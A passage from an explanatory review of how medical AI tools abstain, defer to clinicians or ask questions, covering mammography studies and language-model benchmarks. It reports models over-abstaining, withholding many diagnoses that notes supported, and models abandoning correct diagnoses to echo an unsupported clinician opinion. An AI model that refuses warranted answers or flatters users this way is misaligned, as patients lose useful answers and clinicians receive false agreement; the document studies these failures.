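In triage, the model outperformed the clinicians, and showing every prediction worked better than hiding some. The auditors removed at least half of the benefit of showing them all. Showing every prediction did considerable harm at discharge, where the clinicians outperformed the model. The auditors prevented most of that harm, but they raised performance above that of clinicians alone only at Vanderbilt. At Beth Israel, clinicians would have performed better without the software.

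The study also included an artificial "oracle" that returned the correct answer 95% of the time. In triage at Vanderbilt, the simulated clinicians scored 0.941 when they saw all its predictions. With the decision-tree auditor that predicted errors, they scored 0.772, the same as they did alone, which suggests that the auditor hid nearly every prediction. The oracle's errors were random, so an auditor had no pattern to learn, but hiding predictions that are right 95% of the time is still extreme over-abstention.

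Brown and colleagues also compared error rates between groups defined by race, age and gender. An auditor that mostly hid predictions for one group could deny that group the benefits of the model, but the results did not show this. With the realistic model, hiding some predictions was often fairer than showing them all. Where clinicians were more accurate than the model, however, they were also at least as fair on their own as with an auditor.

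The acceptance rules have some basis in research on alerts, and the results changed little when Brown and colleagues varied the 20% figure. They did not test what happens if either rule is wrong. The second rule is especially important because it prevents falsely reassuring predictions from doing any harm in the simulation, whereas some real clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment accepted bad advice. Outcomes in the records also depend on treatment. If a nurse correctly rates a patient as urgent and fast treatment keeps him out of intensive care, her judgment looks like a false alarm in the data. Brown and colleagues propose a trial in which one group of clinicians would see every prediction, another would see some and a third would see none.

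### Screening with confident answers only

Researchers have tested a simpler division of work on a much larger scale in breast screening. The software labels or settles the examinations it is confident about and leaves the rest to radiologists, without estimating whether it or a radiologist is more likely to be right about each woman. Because most mammograms are normal, even a cautious program can give an answer for many of them.

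*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only if the radiologist had already read the examination and found nothing. It offered no prediction on the remaining 42% or so, which radiologists read as usual. They also read the examinations tagged "normal".

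In the AI group, at least one of the two radiologists used the software. After statistical adjustment, radiologists in this group detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

Most of the extra detection probably came from the alerts. Radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting an alert, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. The increase was largest for ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

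The "normal" tags may have made radiologists less watchful. Among examinations the software rated normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in the smaller control group (0.23 per 1,000). The numbers are small and the groups were not randomized, but automation bias would produce a gap in this direction.

The lack of randomization matters for the main results too. Radiologists could choose whether to use the software for each examination, and some used it for examinations tagged "normal" and switched to their usual viewer for the rest. Before adjustment, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women and the control group had 38.4, so the finding that recalls did not rise depends on the statistical correction. Eisemann and colleagues tested that correction in several ways and got similar results.

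They also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal", radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer to read, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower.

A Dutch study examined a system that settles some cases without a radiologist. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how Verboom and colleagues applied it to 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht, using half to choose the thresholds and half to test them. The model produced a probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty, based on the entropy of its score for the most suspicious region. When the model was certain, the system classified the examination as normal if the probability was low and recalled the woman if it was high. Two radiologists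 read every uncertain examination.

The model settled 38% of examinations, and radiologists would have read the other 62% as usual. The hybrid system had a cancer detection rate of 6.6 per 1,000 and a recall rate of 23.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 for double reading of every examination. It reduced the number of readings without a clear change in accuracy. Software alone would have made 19% of the recall decisions, and Verboom noted that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score, so radiologists would read a larger share of their examinations.

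Researchers have since tested partial automation prospectively. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports on a study in which radiologists skipped mammograms that the software rated low-risk and read only about a third of all examinations. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but recalls also rose by nearly 15%, a less favourable trade-off than the calculation from PRAIM suggested. A programme that stops reading low-risk mammograms also needs to follow those women for years, because a cancer the software missed will appear only when symptoms develop or at a later screening.

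### From recorded readings to clinicians on duty

A deferral rule based on clinicians' average accuracy can be wrong for the clinician who takes the case. Suppose the invented pneumonia tool is right about 80% of patients with scarred lungs, the senior radiologist on the day shift about 90%, and the junior doctor on the night shift about 70%. The two clinicians also average 80%, so with a handover penalty of 0.05 the tool would never defer on these patients. It should defer to the radiologist by day and answer at night.

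Madras and colleagues suggest that a model could learn from a mixture of decision-makers, since people tend to make similar mistakes. CoDoC provides some support for this, as it improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every radiologist in the English data whose readings it had not learned from. However, these radiologists all worked in one national screening programme, and emergency department staff may differ more. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends the theory to experts who vary.

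Accuracy can also change over time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography system on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites, which did not affect care. The new data differed enough from the old that the researchers had to reset the system's thresholds. A deferral rule that relies on the system's scores would need the same correction. Brown and colleagues warn that clinicians who learn that an auditor hides bad predictions may come to trust whatever it shows. If the auditor is out of date, it will then let new errors through to people who have stopped checking.

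Past readings can also mislead because deferred cases are harder than the usual mix. In the Dutch study, the model's area under the curve was 0.96 on the examinations it settled and 0.87 on those it left to radiologists. Cancer was slightly less common in the second group (8.6 per 1,000 compared with 9.8), so a higher rate of disease did not cause the difficulty. Clinicians may find many of the same cases difficult. In the invented example, clinicians erred on 20% of the abstained cases, but their error rate across all 1,000 patients would probably be lower. A deferral rule that used the lower rate would hand over too many patients to clinicians.

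Harder cases also take longer, so the number of examinations removed overstates the time saved. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each examination tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on each of the others. The tagged examinations made up 59.4% of the total but only about 46% of the reading time. The saving would be smaller still if radiologists read more slowly when every examination was difficult.

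Deferral also works only if somebody is free to take the case. Suppose the invented tool would defer on 20 patients during a night shift, but the clinician has time for only 12. The hospital could raise the handover cost, c, until the tool defers only on the 12 patients for whom the clinician has the greatest advantage over the model. The tool would give its own answer for the other eight. Researchers have begun to build such limits into training, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method that controls how much work each expert receives.

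Raising c is unsafe if the tool deferred because the patient was unlike anyone in its training data, since the model's chance of being right is unknown. Such patients need a clinician even if they have to wait, so the hospital should name a second person or service in advance.

The gains reported for CoDoC, the Dutch hybrid system and the auditors also depend on the assumption that clinicians decide a withheld case as they would if there were no AI, which Jabbour and colleagues' results contradict. All three evaluations took the clinician's decision on withheld cases from records made without the AI. PRAIM did not need this assumption because its radiologists read examinations that the software had left untagged, but it had no comparison group that could isolate the effect of the missing tag.

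## Language models that must answer, ask or hand over

The diagnostic models described so far choose from a short list of diagnoses and score each one. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes its answer in ordinary words. During training, it learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and it then writes a reply one token at a time. Doctors can describe a patient in their own words and get back a diagnosis that no developer listed.

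Free text makes abstention harder to define. A reply such as "This may be pneumonia, but consider a scan to rule out a clot" could count as an answer, a request for a test or an abstention. It also has no single number that a hospital could compare with a threshold. But a language model can name the missing fact, which is more useful than leaving a space blank.

### Three alternatives to an answer

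Suppose the hospital rebuilds the invented pneumonia tool around a language model, and the tool estimates a 30% probability of pneumonia for a breathless man of 58. It could ask the doctor, for example, whether the patient is coughing up discoloured phlegm. It could also recommend a test, such as a CT scan, or hand him over to a respiratory specialist. The question takes seconds. The scan costs money and exposes him to radiation. The handover uses a specialist's time but may bring in knowledge the tool lacks.

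The cost rule extends to these choices. As before, a missed pneumonia costs 20, a false alarm 2 and a handover 1. Suppose that a question costs 0.05. Of 100 patients like this man, 30 have pneumonia. If the tool asks about phlegm, 40 say yes, of whom 28 have pneumonia, and 60 say no, of whom 2 have it. The tool then answers "pneumonia" for the 40 and "no pneumonia" for the 60:

```
hand over all 100 patients     100 × 1                         =  100
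ask, then answer               100 × 0.05 + 12 × 2 + 2 × 20    =   69
```

Asking is the better choice because either reply moves the probability out of the abstention band of 5% to 50%. A yes raises it to 70%, and a no lowers it to about 3%. If both replies left it inside the band, the question would only delay the handover. A good system therefore has to detect that information is missing, ask for a fact that could change its answer, and stop asking when no available fact would help.

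### Signals that the answer may be wrong

The simplest signal is stated confidence, a figure such as 85% that the model gives when the software prompts it for one. The model generates that figure as text, like the rest of its reply, so a hospital would have to check how closely such figures match the model's actual accuracy before relying on them.

Token probabilities are a more direct signal, but they depend on the wording as well as the diagnosis. Suppose the invented tool gives a 35% probability to the reply "pneumonia", 25% to "community-acquired pneumonia", 10% to "bacterial pneumonia" and 30% to "heart failure". The three pneumonia replies total 70%, but a rule that required 50% for a single wording would make the tool abstain unnecessarily. Researchers can avoid this by making the model reply with one letter from a list of options, but they still need the probabilities, which some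 companies keep private. For this reason, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had to exclude OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, from *Knowing When to Abstain*.

The software can measure agreement between repeated answers without access to the model's probabilities. It asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the replies that mean the same thing. If seven of the ten replies give some form of pneumonia as the diagnosis, agreement is 70%. The method needs about ten times as much computation as a single answer and, like a deep ensemble, misses errors that the model makes consistently.

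Developers can also give the model an explicit way to decline, either as an extra option in a list or as an instruction to diagnose only if the evidence is sufficient. Alternatively, they can add a separate checker that estimates whether the answer is right. In ASPIRE, one of the methods Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) tested in *DoC*, developers train one small add-on to diagnose and a second to estimate whether the diagnosis is correct.

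*When silence is safer*, a review of abstention by language models in healthcare, finds that most mechanisms are extrinsic, which means they rely on tools outside the model. With an intrinsic mechanism, the model itself abstains, for example because it was trained on cases where it should decline. A hospital can inspect and replace an extrinsic check more easily, but the check may not have access to the calculations that produced the answer.

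The review also distinguishes uncertainty-driven abstention, in which the model withholds a reply because confidence is low, from safety-driven abstention, in which it declines to give information that could lead to harm. A chatbot's refusal to state a lethal dose, discussed earlier as a policy refusal, is safety-driven. Suppose a palliative care doctor asks the invented tool for the highest safe dose of morphine for a breathless patient. If the tool declines because the question mentions a dangerous drug, it may withhold a correct and urgently needed answer.

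Most of the tests described below use either multiple-choice questions or free text, and results from one format may not carry over to the other. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5-mini (2025) and several open models, whose weights anyone can download. It used 1,035 cases from five datasets and revealed each case over several turns of conversation. Average accuracy was 76.9% when the models could choose from a list of diagnoses and 57.0% when they had to name one themselves. The second figure may be too high, because GPT-5-mini judged the free-text replies that simple matching could not score, and two resident physicians who reviewed a sample confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted. An abstention rule that works on multiple-choice questions could therefore have to catch many more errors in a real conversation.

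### Examination questions with a fact removed

A model that abstains as intended should do so rarely when a question contains all the facts and more often when a decisive one is missing. Machcha and colleagues built the MedAbstain benchmark, which allows this comparison. They took 1,007 questions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing examinations, and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private question bank. GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts in each question, picked the one most needed to answer correctly, and rewrote the question without it. The researchers then tested models on both versions, with and without an extra option to abstain.

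They tested four OpenAI models, in versions dated July 2024 to April 2025, and open models of various sizes. The table gives some of the results for AMBOSS when the models had to reason step by step without worked examples.

| Model | Accuracy on complete questions, no abstain option | Abstained on complete questions | Abstained when a key fact was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.4% | 0% | 0% |
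| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Phi-4 | 54.7% | 2.3% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 47.7% | 14.9% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.9% | 56.4% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.6% | 24.0% | 33.7% |

The models that abstained often on the altered questions also abstained often on the complete ones. Removing the most important fact never raised an abstention rate in the table by as much as 10 percentage points. Qwen2.5 7B had the highest abstention rate, but the option to abstain cut its accuracy on complete questions from 45.9% to 24.9%, so many of its abstentions must have replaced correct answers.

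GPT-4.1, by contrast, never abstained when given the option, even though its accuracy fell from 81.9% on complete questions to 65.4% on altered ones. This result calls for some caution, because the paper reports zero abstentions on AMBOSS for all four OpenAI models, even GPT-4.1-nano, which answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly in this setting. The instructions may be partly responsible, since the models were told to select the only correct option but not when abstaining would be correct. Some figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are also identical for complete and altered questions, which suggests an error in the results.

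Machcha and colleagues report that adding the option to abstain increased the models' uncertainty far more than removing a key fact did. They measured uncertainty by the number of answers in each conformal set. Part of this increase is mechanical, because a set that already holds every option grows by one when the researchers add another. For GPT-4.1-nano with step-by-step reasoning, the average set grew by exactly one option, from 5.71 to 6.71, so the larger set is not evidence that the model had become less certain about the diagnosis.

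Worked examples in the prompt seemed to help some models distinguish complete questions from altered ones. Given examples, Qwen3 8B abstained on 6.0% of complete AMBOSS questions and 27.1% of altered ones. But only the examples for altered questions included some where abstaining was correct, so the difference may come from the examples and not from the model's ability to detect a missing fact.

The paper also compares the models' abstentions with human judgement on a small scale. Annotators looked at 49 altered questions that Qwen models had responded to, and judged that a clinician should abstain on 38 of them. The models abstained on 7, and the annotators agreed with 5 of these abstentions. Precision, the share of the models' abstentions that were appropriate, was therefore 71%. Recall, the share of the 38 questions calling for abstention on which the models did abstain, was 13%.

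Machcha and colleagues are too favourable in interpreting the precision as a sign that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily. Abstention was appropriate for 38 of the 49 questions (78%), so a program that abstained at random would have had an expected precision of 78%. The models abstained on 5 of those 38 questions (13%) and on 2 of the other 11 (18%). Seven abstentions are too few to establish that the models did worse than chance, but the result provides no evidence that they chose the right questions.

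Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, removed the correct answer from medical multiple-choice questions, added the option "I abstain", and described the choice as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. The models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question. The format probably strongly favours picking an answer, because a model that sees only a list of possible answers has no evidence about a patient to misjudge. Removing the correct option is less like clinical practice, because the model has all the patient's facts and has to notice that none of the remaining answers fits.

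### Psychiatric notes in stages

Real notes provide a better test of over-abstention because clinicians can judge which ones contain enough information. In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) built the Safe-Psych benchmark from 1,048 anonymized notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. They translated the notes into English with a language model and divided each into up to five sections, covering symptoms, psychiatric history, the psychiatrist's examination, psychological tests and other relevant diagnoses.

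Two psychiatrists independently decided whether each note supported a diagnosis and, if so, which section first made the diagnosis possible. A senior psychiatrist settled disagreements about the diagnosis or whether the note was sufficient. The first two agreed on sufficiency in 90.4% of cases, but much of this agreement arose because most notes were sufficient. A common measure that corrects for chance showed only moderate agreement (0.59, where 1 is perfect). Some of the models' apparent errors will therefore be cases on which psychiatrists also disagree.

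Presacan and colleagues tested nine models available in spring 2026. Three were commercial: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other six were open: two sizes of Gemma 3, Mistral 3.1, Qwen3 32B and two medical models, MedGemma 27B and Med42 8B.

In the first test, the models received the whole note and could abstain. Most still diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes were insufficient for a diagnosis, and Gemma 3 27B diagnosed over 90%. Mistral 3.1 did better on these notes, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the notes that supported a diagnosis.

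At that rate of over-abstention, most abstentions would be unwarranted, because only about 9% of the notes were insufficient. Among 1,000 such notes, 910 would support a diagnosis, and a model that abstained on 60% of those would withhold 546 diagnoses unnecessarily. Even if it also abstained on all 90 insufficient notes, only one abstention in seven would be warranted. A psychiatrist asked to take over that often would have little reason to treat any request as a warning.

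In the second test, the model received the notes one section at a time. At each stage it could diagnose, abstain or ask for clarification, and if it asked, it received the next section. When the prompt requested a diagnosis without mentioning clarification, Mistral 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 asked for more information in over half of the cases where the first section was insufficient. GPT-5.4 did so in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Med42 in fewer than a tenth.

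When explicitly instructed to ask or abstain, the models made premature diagnoses much less often, and more of their diagnoses came at the stage the psychiatrists had chosen. But they also failed to diagnose many patients whose notes eventually contained enough information. Diagnoses made on time were more accurate than premature ones. The test shows less about whether the models ask good questions, because any request for clarification brought up the next section of the notes, whatever the model had asked for.

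Even the medically specialized models, MedGemma and Med42, rarely asked for clarification and often diagnosed from insufficient notes, and their diagnoses were among the least accurate. Extra reasoning did not reliably help. A larger reasoning budget made Gemini 2.5 Flash more accurate, but it still abstained too often, and its rate of unwarranted diagnoses was unstable. In MedAbstain, turning on the reasoning mode of the Qwen models made them slightly less likely to abstain.

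Presacan and colleagues used GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, to classify each reply as a diagnosis, a request for clarification or an abstention. Its labels agreed well with human labels on 149 replies, so its mistakes should not account for the large differences between models, though they could account for small ones.

### One question before the decision

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested how models choose which information to receive, a choice they did not have in Safe-Psych. The study used 50 synthetic patients with 49 different diseases. Each model saw 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of the evidence about each patient, making 200 situations. In each one, it had to give a diagnosis, ask for more information or defer to a clinician, without knowing how much evidence remained. If it asked, it saw a list of the remaining questions, chose one, received the answer from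 the patient's record and then had to diagnose or defer.

Given the same evidence, the three models, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra, did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. With all the evidence available, Gemini diagnosed 92% of the patients, while Qwen asked for more information about half of them, although there was none left. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Yang and Wu turned reasoning off for GPT and did not fix the corresponding settings for the other two models. Still, two hospitals with the same patients and the same three permitted actions could get quite different tools depending on which model they bought.

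Yang and Wu also compared this three-way choice with a choice between diagnosing and abstaining, using only Qwen. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Outcome in 200 situations | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |
| Error rate among the diagnoses (selective risk) | 23% | 28% |

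Letting Qwen ask a question made it less useful, and slightly less reliable when it answered. It lost 43 of the 105 correct diagnoses it had made in the simple version, although 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses became correct diagnoses or deferrals, and 15 of the 63 abstentions became correct diagnoses. The fall in correct diagnoses was statistically significant, but the small fall in wrong ones was not.

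One cause is that Qwen asked for more information in 25 situations where it already had all the available evidence, and each of these ended without a diagnosis. Its choice of question was also little better than chance. In the 105 situations with something left to ask, Yang and Wu compared giving Qwen the fact it requested with giving it a fact drawn at random from the same list. Qwen gave a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after the requested fact and 57.1% after the random one. Of those diagnoses, 64.8% were correct after the requested fact and 66.7% after the random one.

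Asking a question can thus make a model more willing to answer without making its answers more accurate. In 24 of the 105 comparisons, the random fact was the one Qwen had requested. In the other 81, Qwen's question led to a better outcome than the random fact 16 times, a worse one 16 times and an equivalent one 49 times, if a deferral counts as worse than a correct diagnosis but better than an incorrect one. The sample is too small to rule out some benefit, and Yang and Wu drew only one random fact per situation. They also had no clinical judgement of when asking or deferring was appropriate, so their results describe the consequences of each policy but cannot identify the best action for an individual patient.

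The invented calculation about phlegm assumed that the tool would ask a question whose answer could change the decision. Yang and Wu's results suggest that developers should test this assumption separately. A hospital could do so by comparing the tool's questions with a clinician's, or with a fixed list of questions that staff ask about every breathless patient.

### When the reply is an opinion

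A busy doctor may answer the tool's question with an opinion. If the hypothetical tool asks about phlegm and she replies that the team thinks the patient has heart failure, the model may change its diagnosis even though she has added no clinical finding.

Fang and colleagues let each model form a diagnosis from the complete evidence, then presented an incorrect one. They attributed the incorrect diagnosis either to experienced clinicians or to neighbours with no medical training. The models could abstain before and after this advice. Every model's final accuracy was lower when the advice was attributed to clinicians rather than neighbours, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. On the MedQA cases, MedGemma 27B's accuracy was 60.3% after the neighbours' advice and 25.7% after the clinicians'.

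Models that started with the correct diagnosis more often switched to a wrong one than abstained, and many adopted the disease the advice suggested. Part of the gap between advice attributed to clinicians and advice attributed to neighbours came from other differences in wording. For GPT-5-mini, the gap was about 14 points in the main test but only 7 in a control that changed only the description of the source. The remaining effect is still a concern because an unsure doctor may take the model's agreement as independent support when it has only repeated her suggestion.

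It is reasonable for models to defer somewhat to clinicians, since a real clinician may have noticed something not in the record. Opinions could also help: in another version of the test, accuracy rose as more members of a written panel of five clinicians supported the correct diagnosis. But when a reliable diagnosis conflicts with an unsupported opinion, abstaining or asking for the reason would be safer than switching. The models could abstain in these tests but did not do so often enough to prevent the loss of correct diagnoses.

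### Training a model to wait

The tests so far mostly used models with no special training in when to abstain. Ge and colleagues trained a model to make that decision in emergency medical services. It listens to the conversation between patients and ambulance crews but does not ask questions. After every two utterances, it either suggests a diagnosis or defers until it has heard more.

The records give the final diagnosis but not when there was enough evidence for it. To estimate this, Ge and colleagues had a model produce eight diagnoses at each point in a training conversation. They looked for the earliest point after the opening exchanges from which at least six of the eight were correct at every step. They then trained a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, to defer before that point and give the diagnosis from then on.

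A further stage of training used rewards. The model gained 1 point if its first diagnosis was correct, lost 4.5 if it was wrong and lost 1.5 if it never gave one. If p is the chance that the diagnosis is right, these three rewards favour a diagnosis over permanent silence when:

```
p × 1  −  (1 − p) × 4.5  >  −1.5        which means        p > 55%
```

This is the cost rule in another form. The full system also rewarded answering early and staying correct afterwards, which changes the exact threshold. It applied the same penalty to every wrong diagnosis, although missing a stroke is more dangerous than missing a sprained ankle.

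Ge and colleagues tested the trained model on 60 transcribed emergency simulations and 69 conversations from medical history-taking examinations. For comparison, they prompted Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and GPT-6 Sol, released in September 2026, with extended reasoning turned off. To assess the deferrals, they made each model give a diagnosis even where it had deferred. Deferring counted as correct if that diagnosis was wrong, and answering counted as correct if the model's diagnosis was right.

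| Model | First diagnosis correct, emergency | Decisions to defer or answer correct, emergency | First diagnosis correct, history-taking | Decisions to defer or answer correct, history-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, instructions only | 10.6% | 50.3% | 15.9% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, trained with DoC | 76.7% | 79.3% | 51.2% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 56.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 75.0% | 75.8% | 48.8% | 57.4% |

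A small model with the right training performed about as well as much larger commercial ones, which is encouraging for hospitals that want to run a tool on their own computers. The comparison favours DoC in one respect, because it learned from thousands of synthetic emergency conversations while the commercial models had only instructions. With 60 simulations, a difference of 6 points is about four conversations.

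The share of correct decisions reflects both diagnostic skill and the ability to defer at the right time. A model whose forced diagnoses were right 70% of the time would score 70% without ever deferring, so the large improvement over the untrained Qwen3 comes partly from better diagnoses. The gains from the reward stage are somewhat better evidence of improved deferral, because the model could already diagnose well by then. That stage raised the share of correct decisions by 5.6 points on the emergency simulations and 5.8 on the history-taking conversations, while the accuracy of the first diagnosis rose by only 2.3 and 1.0 points.

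An emergency medical technician also worked through the 60 simulations at the same pace as the model. In the run used for this comparison, the model's first diagnosis was correct in 75.0% of simulations and the technician's in 68.3%. By the end of the conversation, the technician was correct in 90.0% and the model in 80.0%. The technician then reviewed the model's suggestions, with the correct diagnoses visible, and rated them helpful in 35 simulations, neutral in 5 and harmful in 20. Wrong diagnoses were the most common complaint. In six simulations the main problem was the timing of the first diagnosis, and in four the model never gave one. A single reviewer cannot establish how often such a tool would help a crew, but harmful ratings in a third of the simulations should be taken seriously.

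### More abstentions or better ones

Instructions and abstain options can make a language model abstain more often, but these tests provide little evidence that the extra abstentions involve the right patients. Mistral 3.1 and Gemma 3 27B made opposite errors on the psychiatric notes, so a hospital that switched from one to the other would get fewer unsupported diagnoses but more unnecessary referrals. Training a model on when to wait is more promising, but even for DoC, the published results do not separate unnecessary deferrals from necessary ones well enough to show how much of the improvement comes from better choices about which cases to defer.

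A hospital could check this before using the invented pneumonia tool by taking 200 past cases that clinicians consider complete, removing a decisive fact from a copy of each, and running the tool on both versions. If the tool abstained on 10% of the complete cases and 70% of the altered ones, it would be responding to the missing facts. If the rates were 60% and 70%, it would mostly be declining to answer regardless of the evidence, and doctors would lose many useful answers for little extra safety.

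## What a withheld answer can tell the clinician

When the hypothetical pneumonia tool abstains, the doctor gets no estimate. But if it abstains at different rates for patients with and without pneumonia, the abstention itself changes the probability that her patient has the disease.

In the cohort of 1,000 breathless adults, the tool abstained on 60 of the 200 with pneumonia and 140 of the 800 without it. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives:

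```
P(pneumonia | abstention)  =  P(abstention | pneumonia) × P(pneumonia) / P(abstention)
                           =  0.30 × 0.20 / 0.20
                           =  30%
```

The probability of pneumonia was 20% before the tool ran, so the abstention is weak evidence of the disease. Of the 640 patients the tool cleared, 15 (2.3%) had pneumonia. A doctor who reads an abstention as a negative result therefore underestimates the risk about thirteenfold.

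Abstention raises the probability of disease only if the tool abstains more often on sick patients than on healthy ones. In intensive care, the sepsis model COMPOSER withheld predictions about half as often for septic hours as for other hours, so an indeterminate result roughly halved the odds of sepsis. If a tool abstained only because one X-ray machine sometimes blurred its images, and staff used that machine for sick and healthy patients alike, abstention would leave the probability unchanged. A hospital has to measure how often each tool abstains on sick and healthy patients, and measure again whenever it changes a threshold.

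The 30% also applies only when the doctor knows nothing else about the patient. If the tool abstained because of a fever and a raised white cell count that the doctor has already taken into account, raising her estimate again would count the same evidence twice.

Some of the clearest measurements of what a missing result can indicate come from cell-free DNA screening, a prenatal test that is not an AI tool. It checks fragments of DNA in a pregnant woman's blood for fetal chromosomal disorders. Roughly 1% to 5% of tests return no result, often because too little of the DNA is fetal. *Implementation of circulating cell-free DNA screening for fetal aneuploidies* cites a 2018 study by Chan and colleagues in which 6.5% of pregnancies without a result had a chromosomal abnormality, compared with 0.2% of controls. Pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, was also more common (11% compared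 with 1.5%).

A second blood sample often produces a result. *Prenatal Genome-Wide Cell-Free DNA Screening* reports that 74 women at a Spanish hospital gave one and 62 of them got a result, which was high-risk for four. *Analysis of retest reliability for pregnant women undergoing cfDNA testing* found many false positives among retests, so it recommends retesting if the stage of pregnancy allows and confirming any positive with an invasive test. Missing results may not have the same clinical significance everywhere. *First‐Trimester Cell‐Free DNA Screening for Common Trisomies Using Rolling‐Circle Amplification*, which had only 40 among 2,729 pregnancies, urges caution in interpreting them.

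### Reasons and next steps

The average pneumonia rate of 30% among abstentions can hide large differences between reasons for abstaining. Suppose the hospital reviews the invented tool's 200 abstentions. Of the 110 patients with borderline scores, 44 had pneumonia (40%), as did 10 of the 50 with blurred X-rays (20%) and 4 of the 15 who were unlike the training cases (27%). The other 25 had no white cell count, and only 2 of them had pneumonia (8%), perhaps because doctors tend to skip blood tests for patients who look well. Even 8% is above the 5% limit below which the tool would call a patient clear.

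The reason also determines what the doctor should do. Repeating a sharp X-ray for a patient with a borderline score would expose her to more radiation and probably return a similar score. A specialist who receives a blurred image may not be able to read it either. The hospital could give each reason its own message and response:

| Cause | Message | Next step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred X-ray | "X-ray too blurred to assess" | Repeat the X-ray | 30 minutes |
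| Missing blood result | "No white cell count in the past 24 hours" | Order that test | 1 hour |
| Borderline score | "Findings do not settle whether this is pneumonia" | Order a different test, such as a CT scan | 4 hours |
| Unfamiliar case | "Patient unlike those used to test this tool" | Ask a respiratory specialist to assess her | 1 hour |

These time limits are also invented, and a real hospital would set them according to its staffing and how ill the patient is. When a limit expires, the case should pass to a named person so that the abstention does not delay care indefinitely. A doctor should treat an unstable patient without waiting for any of these steps.

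An answer can be withheld for several reasons at once, and one may cause another. For example, a blurred image may look unlike the training images, so the software should request a new X-ray and analyze it before referring a stable patient to a specialist.

For the 67-year-old woman whose screen was empty, a bad message would be:

```
No pneumonia prediction available. Error code 17.
```

A hurried doctor might read only the first two words. The code also suggests a technical fault, and nothing tells her what to do. A better message would be:

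```
Pneumonia NOT ASSESSED. This is not a negative result.
Reason: the 14:10 X-ray is blurred over the lower right lung.
Next step: repeat the X-ray by 14:45. The tool will then run again.
If the new image is also blurred, call the duty radiologist.
Do not delay treatment if she is getting worse.
```

### "No match" in brain tumours

Pathologists already act on withheld answers when they use the Heidelberg classifier, which identifies brain tumours from DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on the DNA. Capper, Jones and colleagues trained it on 2,801 samples in 91 classes, nine of them tumour-free tissue (*DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours*, 2018). It gives each class a score, and the scores add up to 1. If no class, or family of closely related classes, reaches 0.9, the classifier reports "no match".

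Capper and colleagues ran the classifier alongside ordinary pathology on 1,104 tumours, many of them rare or difficult cases referred by other hospitals. The classifier found no match for 127 (12%). The researchers then mapped the tumours so that those with similar methylation lay close together. Many of the unmatched tumours lay at the edges of the known classes or away from them, often beside other unmatched tumours. Two neighbouring tumours, both from girls, were the only ones in the study with many extra copies of a particular stretch of chromosome 6. This suggested a type of tumour that nobody had described.

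Pathologists around the world uploaded cases to the classifier's website, which had analysed over 160,000 profiles by October 2024. *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification* (Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2026) describes how the number of unmatched uploads prompted a search for new types. The researchers looked for clusters among these uploads and checked the clusters against genetic tests, tissue staining and clinical records. The latest version of the classifier has 184 subclasses, and the World Health Organization now recognizes several of the new types. Tumours in one new class have extra copies of genes from the PLAG family. The stretch of chromosome 6 in the two girls' tumours contains such a gene, though this does not prove that their tumours belong to the class.

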